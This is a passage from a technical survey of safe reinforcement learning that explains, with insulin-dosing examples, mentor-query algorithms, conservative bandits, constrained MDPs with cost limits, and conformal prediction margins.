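*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does not require finitely many states. Its idealised agent considers a set of plausible models and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Suppose the usual dose scores 0.6 in every model, while a new dose scores 0.9 in a model with 95% probability and 0.1 in a model with 5% probability. The new dose is better on average, at 0.86, but an agent that considers both models won't try it. A setting controls how many models the agent considers, and with a less pessimistic setting it would ignore the second model and give the new dose.

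Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can also defer to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough and its class of models meets certain conditions, then with probability at least 1−δ it never causes an unprecedented event. Its performance also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. This performance guarantee is again relative to the situation the agent is already in. The safety theorem covers only unprecedented events, so it does not cover a severe low that has already happened under the physician's treatment.

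Both approaches use Bayesian inference, which requires a prior that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and enough computing power to update that prior. In complex environments, this inference is usually intractable.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replaced the prior with an assumption about similar situations. In their 2024 model, the payoff μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is the conditional chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, so by the chain rule the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. Regret compares this product with the mentor's on the same states:

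regret = μ₁(s₁, π_m(s₁)) ⋯ μ_T(s_T, π_m(s_T)) − μ₁(s₁, a₁) ⋯ μ_T(s_T, a_T),

where π_m is the mentor's policy. If the mentor's actions would give a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's give 95%, the regret is 0.03.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because a hospital sees whether a patient was harmed but not how likely the harm was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for regret to go to zero as the horizon grows, and for the number of questions to grow more slowly than the horizon, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient. Regret going to zero means that a learner preparing for a longer run can set its caution so that its total extra risk is smaller, not that the risk falls during a run.

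Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that this is impossible in general. For any learner that asks for help so rarely, there are problems where the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the construction, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

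For example, suppose a learner makes a million decisions and can ask 1,000 questions, with 10,000 sections and a peak risk of 1 in 20,000. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of decisions. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through.

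### Ask when no similar state has come up

The impossibility proof relies on a mentor whose choices can switch arbitrarily from one section to the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One version of their theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the states can force the best learner to make. Even rules of the form "give the high dose above a certain glucose level" have infinite Littlestone dimension if glucose can take any value, because the opponent can keep choosing levels in the range where the answer is still unknown. The other version allows such rules because it measures complexity by VC dimension instead, but it requires the states to be random enough that they do not concentrate on a few chosen points.

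They also assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μₜ(s, π_m(s)) − μₜ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Suppose a physician gives a high dose at 200 mg/dl, and L is 0.0001 per mg/dl. Giving the same dose at 190 mg/dl, instead of the dose the physician would give at that level, then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Without an assumption of this kind, a single mistake could be fatal, and no learner is guaranteed to avoid every mistake.

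The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts the mentor's actions, with a check for unfamiliar states. At each step, it does the following:

1. The ordinary learner proposes an action.
2. The algorithm finds the most similar stored state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the algorithm asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
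4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The algorithm also occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, to train the ordinary learner. That learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check for unfamiliar states limits how much risk each one adds. When the algorithm acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most ε away, so a mistake adds at most Lε to the risk.

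The algorithm can run without a value for L, unlike SafeOpt, which uses its smoothness constants to determine what is safe. But the limit on risk is proportional to L, so a hospital that doesn't know L can't calculate how safe the learner will be over a particular course.

### Why regret needs two sequences of states

The 2024 model covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, and it judges the learner and the mentor on the same states. In an MDP, they can end up in different places. Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned by starting from the same state and acting alone:

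regret = E[Σ r(sₜᵐ, π_m(sₜᵐ))] − E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)],

where sₜᵐ is the state the mentor would have reached at step t. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T−1. If regret used only the learner's own states, it would be close to zero.

Their proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every decision. The first reduction makes the learner ask for that action at random, k times on average, and update only when it asks. This multiplies the limit on its mistakes by at most about T/k. For example, a learner that makes at most one mistake with constant feedback makes at most ten on average if it asks at a tenth of the steps.

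The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. If the learner makes at most M mistakes on average, the total extra risk is at most LεM.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof uses what the mentor would earn in the learner's states to split the regret into two parts. The first is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and the second is the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the learner's states. To bound the first part, the proof treats certain transition probabilities as the payoffs of the catastrophe problem. This works because the learner never observes payoffs, so the same run satisfies the safety bound for every choice of payoffs that meets the assumptions.

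The total regret is then at most M + T × (the extra risk). The factor T appears because one mistake can lose all of the remaining reward. As far as Plaut and colleagues knew, this was the first proof that a learner can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets.

### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm has to balance random questions, which reduce the number of mistakes, against questions about unfamiliar states, which limit the harm from each mistake. For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and have the algorithm ask at random about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it then makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Multiplying this number by ε gives an extra risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)).

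With n = 1 and T = 10,000, ε is 0.01, and there are 1,000 random questions and about ten mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.1. The same result takes far longer to reach with more numbers per state.

| Numbers describing the state, n | Decisions before the extra risk falls to 0.1 | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10³ |
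| 2 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10²¹ |

At one decision per second, 10²² decisions would take about 300 trillion years. In every row, the learner still asks for help at one step in ten, because in these formulas the rate of asking falls exactly as fast as the extra risk. For n = 10, halving the risk requires about four million times as many decisions. Restoring the logarithm in the bound, with all other constants set to 1, raises the number of decisions from 10²² to about 10⁷¹.

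The main reason is that the mentor may have to answer questions in every part of the state space. With a spacing of 0.01, covering a line takes about 100 questions, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes about 10²⁰. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained regret with the same exponent for infinite-state problems in which every error is recoverable, so irreversibility does not explain the exponent.

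These figures are upper limits for the worst case. A real hospital's patients occupy only a small part of the possible state space, and existing records could replace many of the questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from recorded data for this reason, but their theorem does not cover this. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The 2024 version had slightly different rates, and for n = 10 it would reach a risk of 0.1 after 10²¹ decisions but would ask for help with nearly a third of them.

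### Asking whether an action is safe

A mentor has to be available at each decision. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) instead lets the learner save its questions until a run is over. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, then asks an expert, called an oracle, whether particular actions would have been safe in states the learner has already visited. The expert answers only yes or no, without anyone having to take the action.

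SABRE assumes that the true safety rule belongs to a known class, such as "a dose is safe up to some limit". If the expert has called 4 units safe and 8 units unsafe in some state, the limit could be anywhere in between. SABRE gives at most 4 units there until further answers narrow the range. In general, it uses only policies that are safe under every rule consistent with the answers so far, together with one policy known to be safe from the start.

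So if the assumptions hold, it is certain never to take an unsafe action during learning. The probability 1−δ applies only to the quality of the final policy.

SABRE begins by rewarding itself for reaching states where the possible safety rules disagree. It pursues the actual reward only after it has asked about enough of these states. Bennett and colleagues explain that a simpler learner, which pursued reward from the start and asked about uncertain actions as they came up, might rarely visit the states it most needs to ask about.

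The number of questions grows with the square of the horizon and only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Cutting the tolerated loss from 10% to 0.1% roughly triples the number of questions but requires at least 100 times as many runs. The number of runs also rises steeply with the horizon. For problems with a small table of states, the bound on runs contains the horizon to the eighth power, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 256.

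Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial problem with four actions and five steps per run. The learner could work out the safety rule quickly on a low-reward route or slowly on a high-reward one. In five repetitions of 7,000 runs each, SABRE took no unsafe actions and queried roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Its final policy was close to optimal. A standard algorithm without safety constraints reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning.

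The experiment does not test SABRE's main assumption, that its class of rules contains the true one, because the researchers chose a class that did. If the true rule is missing, SABRE can classify a harmful action as certainly safe and take it. SABRE also starts each run afresh, so it avoids traps with help from both resets and an expert who recognises the traps.

### Learning from limited damage

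Without a mentor or an oracle, a learner has to cause some damage to find out what is dangerous. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept some damage but limit how much occurs. After each action, their learner receives a signal of 1 if damage occurred and 0 if it didn't.

For single decisions with a standard of zero risk, the rule is to drop an action the first time it causes damage, so safe actions are never dropped. An action that causes damage with probability μ lasts for 1/μ tries on average. Suppose a hospital compares ten doses, three of which cause severe lows in 10%, 5% and 1% of patients. On average, at most 10 + 20 + 100 = 130 patients receive an unsafe dose before the hospital has dropped all three, and three patients have a severe low. If the hospital chooses evenly among the remaining doses, the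 theorem limits the expected total to about 1,270 patients.

The total number of patients given unsafe doses stays bounded however long the hospital continues. Regret in bandit problems normally keeps growing, because finding the best action means distinguishing it from others that are almost as good, which is harder than finding the unsafe ones.

A zero-risk standard would eventually rule out every insulin dose, since all carry some risk. Castellano and colleagues therefore also allow a tolerated rate of severe lows, and use a sequential test that weighs the evidence after each patient. With a tolerated rate of 5%, a margin of 2.5 percentage points and a 5% chance of wrongly dropping a safe dose, the test needs at most about 300 patients on average to identify an unsafe dose. Around 15 of them would have a severe low if the dose's true rate were just above 5%. The test is not reliable for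 doses with a rate between 2.5% and 5%.

In an MDP, an action can be unsafe because of where it leads. Castellano and colleagues mark an action as unsafe if it has caused damage, or if it has led to a state where every action is already marked. The marks therefore spread backwards from the damage. This resembles the elimination process used to compute a shield, except that the learner discovers the transitions by trying them.

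The expected number of trials needed to find every unsafe action is at most

(ℓ+1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA+1),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and ℓ is the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can show. With 100 states, two actions, ρ = 1% and a delay of 5, this is about 640,000 trials. The theorem also lets the learner choose the state in which each trial begins. A hospital can't do this with patients, and a learner stuck in Hell can't do it either. The method therefore limits how often harm occurs, but assumes that the learner can carry on after it.

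### Can a learner recognise an unfamiliar situation?

The theorems on asking for help require exact distances between states that reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. The spots look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, the distance between them has to be large. Choosing a suitable distance measure therefore requires already knowing something about the danger.

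Experiments suggest that detecting unfamiliar situations is difficult in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes his group's tests on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall.

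The researchers then let the program hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. With one of the two best methods, the program asked for help when it gave no single action a high probability. With the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut points out that asking at random works because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun, so help can still arrive after the mistake. It would not work if pursuing the wrong goal were fatal.

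The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. The policy can be poor, since the theorems guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. A tired physician who once gives the wrong answer breaks this assumption. The algorithm stores that answer and can rely on it to give the same dose to every similar patient.

A mentor who is safe alone may also be less safe when taking over from a machine. For example, a physician may not know how to continue an unusual treatment that she would never have started. The 2025 theorem partly accounts for this, because its regret includes the harm from reaching states where the mentor does badly. It still requires the mentor's actions to carry over between similar states, including states that the mentor has never managed.

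Human help may also come too late, or there may be too few people to answer. Plaut suggests that the system do nothing, or follow a fallback policy, until someone responds. He argues that high-stakes systems should not run without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to deploy them without it.

In one of his group's projects, language models that used software tools were allowed to quit a task. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, a prompt with specific instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Another language model gave the scores. The experiment did not include a prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so it can't show whether the option to quit caused the changes.

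Liaw and Plaut proved in 2026 that a learner can also manage without a mentor if it has a safe fallback whose reward is always zero. The learner has a measure of how far each state is from familiar ones, and a trained policy that is known to do well in familiar states. Since rewards cannot drop suddenly with distance, it can try the policy in slightly less familiar states with limited loss, and use the fallback everywhere else. Its average regret goes to zero. However, the theorem assumes that states arrive independently of what the learner does, so it covers repeated single decisions but not a course of treatment.

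## From 2020: keeping to a baseline or a cost limit while learning

The fallback in Liaw and Plaut's theorem always has a reward of zero. A hospital usually has a much better one, the treatment it already uses and trusts. The hospital can let a learner experiment as long as patients as a group do nearly as well as they would have under this baseline. If it counts severe lows separately, it can instead require that their expected number stay under a limit for every policy the learner tries. Both requirements apply from the first patient, when the learner knows least.

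### Saving up for an experiment

The baseline approach started with single decisions. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Let μ₀ be the baseline's average score, which the company knows, and α the fraction it is willing to lose. After every round t, the learner's credit must not be negative:

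credit = μ(a₁) + ⋯ + μ(aₜ) − (1−α)μ₀t ≥ 0,

where μ(a) is the average score of action a. Each round with the baseline adds αμ₀ to the credit. An untested action might score zero, so the learner has to assume that trying it costs (1−α)μ₀.

Suppose the usual dose scores 0.8 on average and α is 0.2. The first ten patients then receive the following doses.

| Patient | Dose | Change in guaranteed credit | Guaranteed credit afterwards |
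|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Usual | +0.16 each | 0.64 |
| 5 | New | −0.64 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | Usual | +0.16 each | 0.64 |
| 10 | New | −0.64 | 0 |

If the new dose averages 0.9, the true credit after ten patients is 1.8, but two trials are too few to show this. With Wu and colleagues' simplest confidence interval and δ = 5%, the new dose's lower limit rises above zero only after 34 trials averaging 0.9. After about 670 trials, the lower limit passes 0.64, and from then on the new dose no longer uses up credit.

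Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on UCB, a standard method that always picks the action with the highest plausible average. Before following UCB's choice, it calculates the lowest plausible credit that would remain. If this is below zero, it uses the baseline instead. With probability at least 1−δ, the credit stays at or above zero in every round, and the regret over n rounds is of the order of

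√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline and L is a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Ordinary UCB would also incur the first term. The second is the price of caution, and it hardly grows with n. Wu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a price of the order of K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only to the final total.

A simpler plan would be to save up enough credit to cover all of UCB's possible losses before starting to learn. If UCB could lose up to 500 points, the hospital would have to give the usual dose to 500/0.16 = 3,125 patients first.

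Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation with a baseline that averaged 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α = 0.1, the algorithm's average regret eventually came close to UCB's. An older algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds, because it only has to meet the constraint at the end.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to decisions that depend on the situation, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, rather than their averages, when the baseline's reward is constant and known.

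Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, use no credit. Their algorithm ranks search results with the current policy while it trains a new one on the records. It switches only when the lower bound for the new policy reaches the upper bound for the current one, much like SPIN's rule for changing environments. They prove that, at any given time, the algorithm avoids switching to a worse policy with probability at least 1−2δ, or 90% for δ = 5%. But it checks the bounds after every search, so the risk can build up. It also computes them from the same records it used for training, which Thomas and colleagues avoided by setting test data aside. The proof accounts for neither problem.

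### When the baseline stops earning credit

In a bandit, going back to the baseline always rebuilds the learner's margin above the required performance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) shows why this can fail in an MDP. After some experiments, the learner may be in a state that the baseline would never have reached, and the baseline may do badly there.

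For example, suppose a patient who would score 0.8 a day under the usual treatment has several lows during an experiment and becomes less able to notice the next one. Back on the usual treatment, the patient scores only 0.5 a day. The constraint still uses the 0.8 the patient would have scored without the experiment, so with α = 0.2 it requires 0.64 a day. Each day on the baseline therefore reduces the credit by 0.14.

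It is also harder to define what the learner should match. Garcelon and colleagues take the sequence of policies that the learner has actually chosen and compare its expected reward with that of using the baseline from the start. If they compared rewards actually earned instead, even the best possible policy could break the constraint through bad luck. Long-run averages would ignore what happens in the first weeks. The learner's expected reward over all the ways its training might have gone would be better than either in principle, but the hospital sees only one of those ways and can't estimate the others.

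The learner runs each policy for a stretch of steps and has to check a new policy before running it. The algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates what every past policy earned in the worst model consistent with the data, and subtracts an allowance for the state in which each stretch began. It then adds the new policy's worst-case result. That result depends on how long the new policy might run, so each stretch may be at most one step longer than the one before. If the total falls short, CUCRL2 runs the baseline for that stretch.

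The constraint holds at every step with high probability, and regret grows with the square root of the number of steps T, as it does for the same algorithm without the constraint. However, the number of steps on the baseline can also grow as √T, whereas Garcelon and colleagues describe it as constant in the bandit case. The proof assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and the bound grows with the longest average time this takes. If an injury is permanent, that time is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover the traps of the previous section.

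Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on an inventory problem in which a manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version often broke it early on, especially when α was small. The theorem does not explain why CUCRL2 performed so well, because with seven stock levels, seven order sizes and δ = 5%, its limit on the number of baseline steps is over 300,000 for any α, more than four times the length of a run. The tests also used a more accurate estimate of the credit, which the regret proof does not cover.

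The problem is much easier if every run has a fixed length and starts afresh. A whole course of treatment then corresponds to one round in the bandit, and the number of courses that follow the baseline grows only logarithmically.

But credit now passes from one patient to another. With α = 0.2, four patients on the usual treatment build up enough credit for the fifth to receive a policy that might score zero. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that most work on conservative exploration relies on saving credit in this way. It instead requires the expected reward of every run to be close to the baseline's, so good results for earlier patients cannot make up for a bad policy later.

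### Why optimistic learners keep breaking the limit

A learner can satisfy a reward constraint and still cause harm, because high rewards can offset very low ones. A constrained MDP sets a separate limit d on expected cost. In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta analysed exploration in constrained MDPs where the learner does not know the transition probabilities or the costs.

Most algorithms for efficient exploration are optimistic. They consider the models consistent with the data, choose the one with the highest achievable reward, and follow the best policy for that model. Either the policy is as good as the model predicts, or its results rule the model out.

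Optimism about cost is more dangerous. A learner that uses the lowest plausible cost of each policy will try policies that are over the limit until it has enough data to rule them out. Estimation errors typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Suppose the policy used in course k can be over the limit by as much as 10/√k severe lows. The total excess is then at most about 190 after 100 courses and about 2,000 after 10,000 courses. The average excess per course falls from 1.9 to 0.2, but the total grows more than tenfold and keeps growing without bound.

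Some bounds on total violation are weaker than they look because they let good and bad courses cancel. Let C_k be the expected cost of the policy used in course k. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give the usual measure in earlier work as

(C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + ⋯ + (C_K − d).

Suppose the limit is 25 severe lows, and the learner uses policies with an expected cost of 35 for 50 courses and 15 for another 50. The first group is 10 over the limit and the second 10 under, so the sum is zero. Half of the patients nevertheless received a policy that broke the limit. The strong violation counts only the excess,

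max(0, C₁ − d) + ⋯ + max(0, C_K − d),

and comes to 500.

Such cancellation is a realistic risk with the Lagrangian method. As its penalty rises and falls, the policies' costs can swing above and below the limit, so that the average cost is acceptable even though many of the policies exceed the limit.

### Pessimism about cost

To avoid breaking the limit at all, a learner can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, running a policy only if its highest plausible cost is within the limit. At the start, almost any policy could plausibly exceed the limit, so the learner also needs a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin ξ.

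The margin gives it room to explore. Suppose the physicians' treatment causes 15 severe lows on average over 1,000 days and the limit is 25, so the margin is 10. An untested policy could cause a low every day. If the learner chooses it at random with probability p and otherwise follows the physicians, the expected number of lows could be as high as

15(1−p) + 1,000p,

which stays within the limit for p up to about 1%. Once the data show that the new policy causes at most 40 lows, p can rise to 40%, and once they show at most 25, the learner can use it every time. If the physicians' treatment caused 24 lows, the learner could start with only one course in a thousand.

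The guarantee covers only the average over this random choice, so the one patient in 100 who receives the untested policy may face a risk far above the limit.

According to *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), algorithms by Liu et al. (2021), Bura et al. (2022) and Stradi et al. (2025) use a known strictly safe policy to keep every policy within the limit with high probability. Li and colleagues extend this guarantee to problems with several goals, such as controlling glucose and reducing injections. One of their algorithms explores before anyone has weighted the goals, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without treating more patients.

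How much violation they can rule out depends on what the hospital knows. If it knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, then with high probability there is no violation. The same holds if it knows the policy but not the costs, because the algorithm can estimate them cautiously while running the policy. If it knows neither, the algorithm has to find a safe policy first, and the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

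The gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of courses, so making the gap ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many courses. These results apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, where each course has a fixed length and starts afresh. "Zero violation" means only that no policy's average cost exceeds the limit.

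In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) study policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. They calculate how many runs are enough for an update to turn one safe policy into another with a chosen probability. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), as researchers run it in practice, has no such confidence level. The algorithm from Mestres and colleagues can reuse runs from earlier policies and can recover from a policy slightly over the limit. Because the optimisation problem is so hard, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only to a point that meets the standard conditions for a local optimum, so a better safe policy may exist. They report better results than existing methods in simulated navigation and cart-pole tasks.

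### The price of a strict limit

A hospital could accept a final policy that slightly exceeds the limit, which researchers call approximate feasibility, or insist on one that stays within it, which they call strict feasibility. Strict feasibility takes more data, and how much more depends on the safety margin.

Suppose the estimates of expected cost can be wrong by e. To be sure of meeting the limit d, the learner aims for an estimated cost low enough that the true cost cannot exceed d. For simplicity, treat this as lowering the limit by e. The lost reward is easy to bound by mixing two policies. Take the best policy within the original limit, and replace it with the strictly safe policy in a fraction e/ξ of courses. The strictly safe policy costs at least ξ less than the limit, so the mixture's cost is at most

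d − (e/ξ)ξ = d − e.

It therefore meets the lowered limit, and if rewards are never negative, it gives up at most a fraction e/ξ of the best policy's reward.

With an error of 1, the loss is at most 10% if the margin is 10 severe lows, but it could be 50% if the margin is 2. Reducing it to 10% again requires an error of 0.2, which takes 25 times as many courses. The amount of data grows with 1/ξ², and if no policy is strictly safe, this argument gives no guarantee however much data the hospital collects. Li and colleagues list work by Vaswani et al. (2022) among methods that achieve zero or bounded violation, often by tightening the limit in this way or assuming a strictly safe policy.

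### Which policy does the hospital use?

Many theorems about CMDPs concern the average of all the policies a learner tried. In the earlier example, a learner that alternates between policies with costs of 35 and 15 has an average cost of 25. When training ends, the hospital could choose a single policy, but it might be the one with a cost of 35. It could instead keep all of them and choose one at random for each patient, but few hospitals would want to run a treatment this way.

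Recent work therefore aims for last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the final policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, stabilise the Lagrangian method by adding two terms to its objective. One rewards some randomness in the policy's actions, and the other discourages extreme penalties. Together they reduce the oscillations, so the learner settles near a single policy.

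Müller et al. had already obtained a last-iterate guarantee for unknown problems with a small table of states in 2024. Tran and colleagues report that the number of runs in that bound grows as ε⁻¹⁴, where ε is the tolerated loss of reward and excess cost, and they reduce this to ε⁻⁶. Halving ε now multiplies the number of runs by 64 instead of 16,384. The best known lower bound grows only as ε⁻², which would multiply it by four, so much of the required number of runs may come from the methods or their analysis.

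Their bounds also cover problems with too many states to list, provided that known features describe rewards, costs and transitions well enough. The safety margin matters even more here than in the simple argument above. If the features can also represent the policies exactly, the bound for the version that reuses old data grows as

H¹⁶ / (ξ⁶ε⁶),

where H is the horizon. For a fixed error and margin, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of runs by about 65,000, and halving the margin multiplies it by 64.

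Tran and colleagues ran the experiment on a synthetic problem small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Over 15,000 updates, the version with the added terms settled down much sooner than the ordinary Lagrangian method. It also had much smaller swings in a comparison over 30 random seeds. Under the theorem, earlier policies can exceed the limit during training, and the final one may still exceed it by about ε, so this guarantee suits a hospital that trains in a simulator better than one that learns on patients.

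### Limits on every step

Even the strong violation lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones within a course. Suppose each of ten steps should have a cost of at most 0.2, and the limit for the course is 2. A course with nine steps at 0.1 and one at 1.0 totals 1.9, which is within the limit, although one step was at five times the safe level. Xiong and colleagues instead add up the excess at each step, which gives 0.8 for this course.

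The SUCBVI algorithm doesn't need a safe policy to start with. It initially assumes that every state is safe, then records which states turn out to be unsafe and which transitions occur. It uses these records to work out which other states to avoid, through the same elimination process as a shield. Because it has to enter some unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe, it can't guarantee zero violations.

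For S states, A actions, runs of H steps and T steps in total, the violation is at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²AH².

Xiong and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than √(ST) in the worst case. With 100 states, two actions and runs of ten steps, the second term of the upper bound is two million, even without constants and logarithms. Each step can add at most 1 to the violation, so the bound is uninformative for the first two million steps.

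If every unsafe state exceeds the safe level by a clear margin, the total violation stays bounded however long learning continues. A state that exceeds the level by 0.1 takes roughly 100 visits to identify, which adds about 10 to the total. One that exceeds it by 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 visits and adds about 100. A smaller excess can therefore add more to the total violation, because the learner takes much longer to detect it.

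SUCBVI needs a measurement of how dangerous each state is, but a physician may only be able to say whether an action was safe. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, work with such yes-or-no answers and ask for more than a safe next step. At every step t, their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, must satisfy

Pr(every action from step t to the end of the run is safe) ≥ 1−δ.

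SABRE, the earlier algorithm that learned from yes-or-no answers, assumed that the learner always has a safe action. Wachi and colleagues object that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action in a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall.

They replace this assumption with a known cautious policy that changes the state by a limited amount at each step. Departing from that policy may change the state more, in proportion to the size of the departure. They also assume that similar states and actions are similarly safe, and that the chance of a "safe" answer follows a model such as logistic regression.

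A simplified example shows how this limits the learner. Suppose that under the cautious policy a patient's glucose changes by at most 5 mg/dl per step, and that each extra unit of insulin can lower it by up to 20 more. The patient is at 130 mg/dl, ten steps remain, and 70 is the lowest safe level. The cautious policy could bring glucose down to 80 at worst, but one extra unit could bring it down to 60, so the learner cannot give it. With only five steps left, the worst case after an extra unit would be 85, so the learner could give it.

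Wachi and colleagues report that LoBiSaRL was safer than existing methods in their experiments and gave up little reward. But its assumption about the cautious policy also has to hold in every state, including when the car is moving at 100 km/h. Even if the car brakes hard, it travels more than 20 metres in the next second, so the limit on how far the state can change in a second would have to be at least that large. Over ten seconds, the learner would have to allow for 200 metres of movement. The assumption is more useful for systems that never move fast.

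## From 2022: calibrated risk limits and guarantees for language models

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a prediction model was on past cases and uses those errors to put a margin around the next prediction. It works with any prediction model and, unlike the algorithms in the previous section, doesn't require a small table of states or assumptions about how quickly the world can change. Researchers have since extended it from making predictions to choosing actions, and have applied this and older methods to language models.

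### A margin from past errors

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a patient's lowest glucose level after a dose. It checks the model on 19 patients whose outcomes it knows and ranks the 19 errors from smallest to largest. For n past patients and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use this rule to control robots. For α = 10%, r is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 22 mg/dl and the model predicts 100 for the next patient, the interval runs from 78 to 122.

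This interval contains the true value with probability at least 90%. If the next patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, and the interval misses the true value only if that error is one of the two largest. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 patients was equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the intervals are then wide.

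The 90% is an average over patients. If one patient in ten is frail and the model is always badly wrong about frail patients, the interval can miss every one of them and still meet its target. Small miss rates also require many past cases, because the rank r cannot exceed n. Nine patients are enough for α = 10%, but 19,999 are needed for α = 0.005%, the daily limit that kept the risk of a 1,000-day course below 5%.

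### When the learner changes the data

Exchangeability fails once the hospital changes its dosing. Suppose the interval misses for 5% of patients on low doses and 30% of patients on high doses. Physicians give low doses 80% of the time, so the overall miss rate is 10%, as intended. A new policy that gives high doses 80% of the time raises the miss rate to 25%, even though the model and the patients are the same.

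One repair is to give past patients importance weights, as in the 2015 certificates. Patients who received low doses get a weight of 0.25, and those who received high doses get a weight of 4. The hospital then widens the margin until the weighted share of misses is at most 10%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers on such conformal off-policy prediction, one by Taufiq and colleagues (2022) on contextual bandits and one by Zhang, Shi and Luo (2023).

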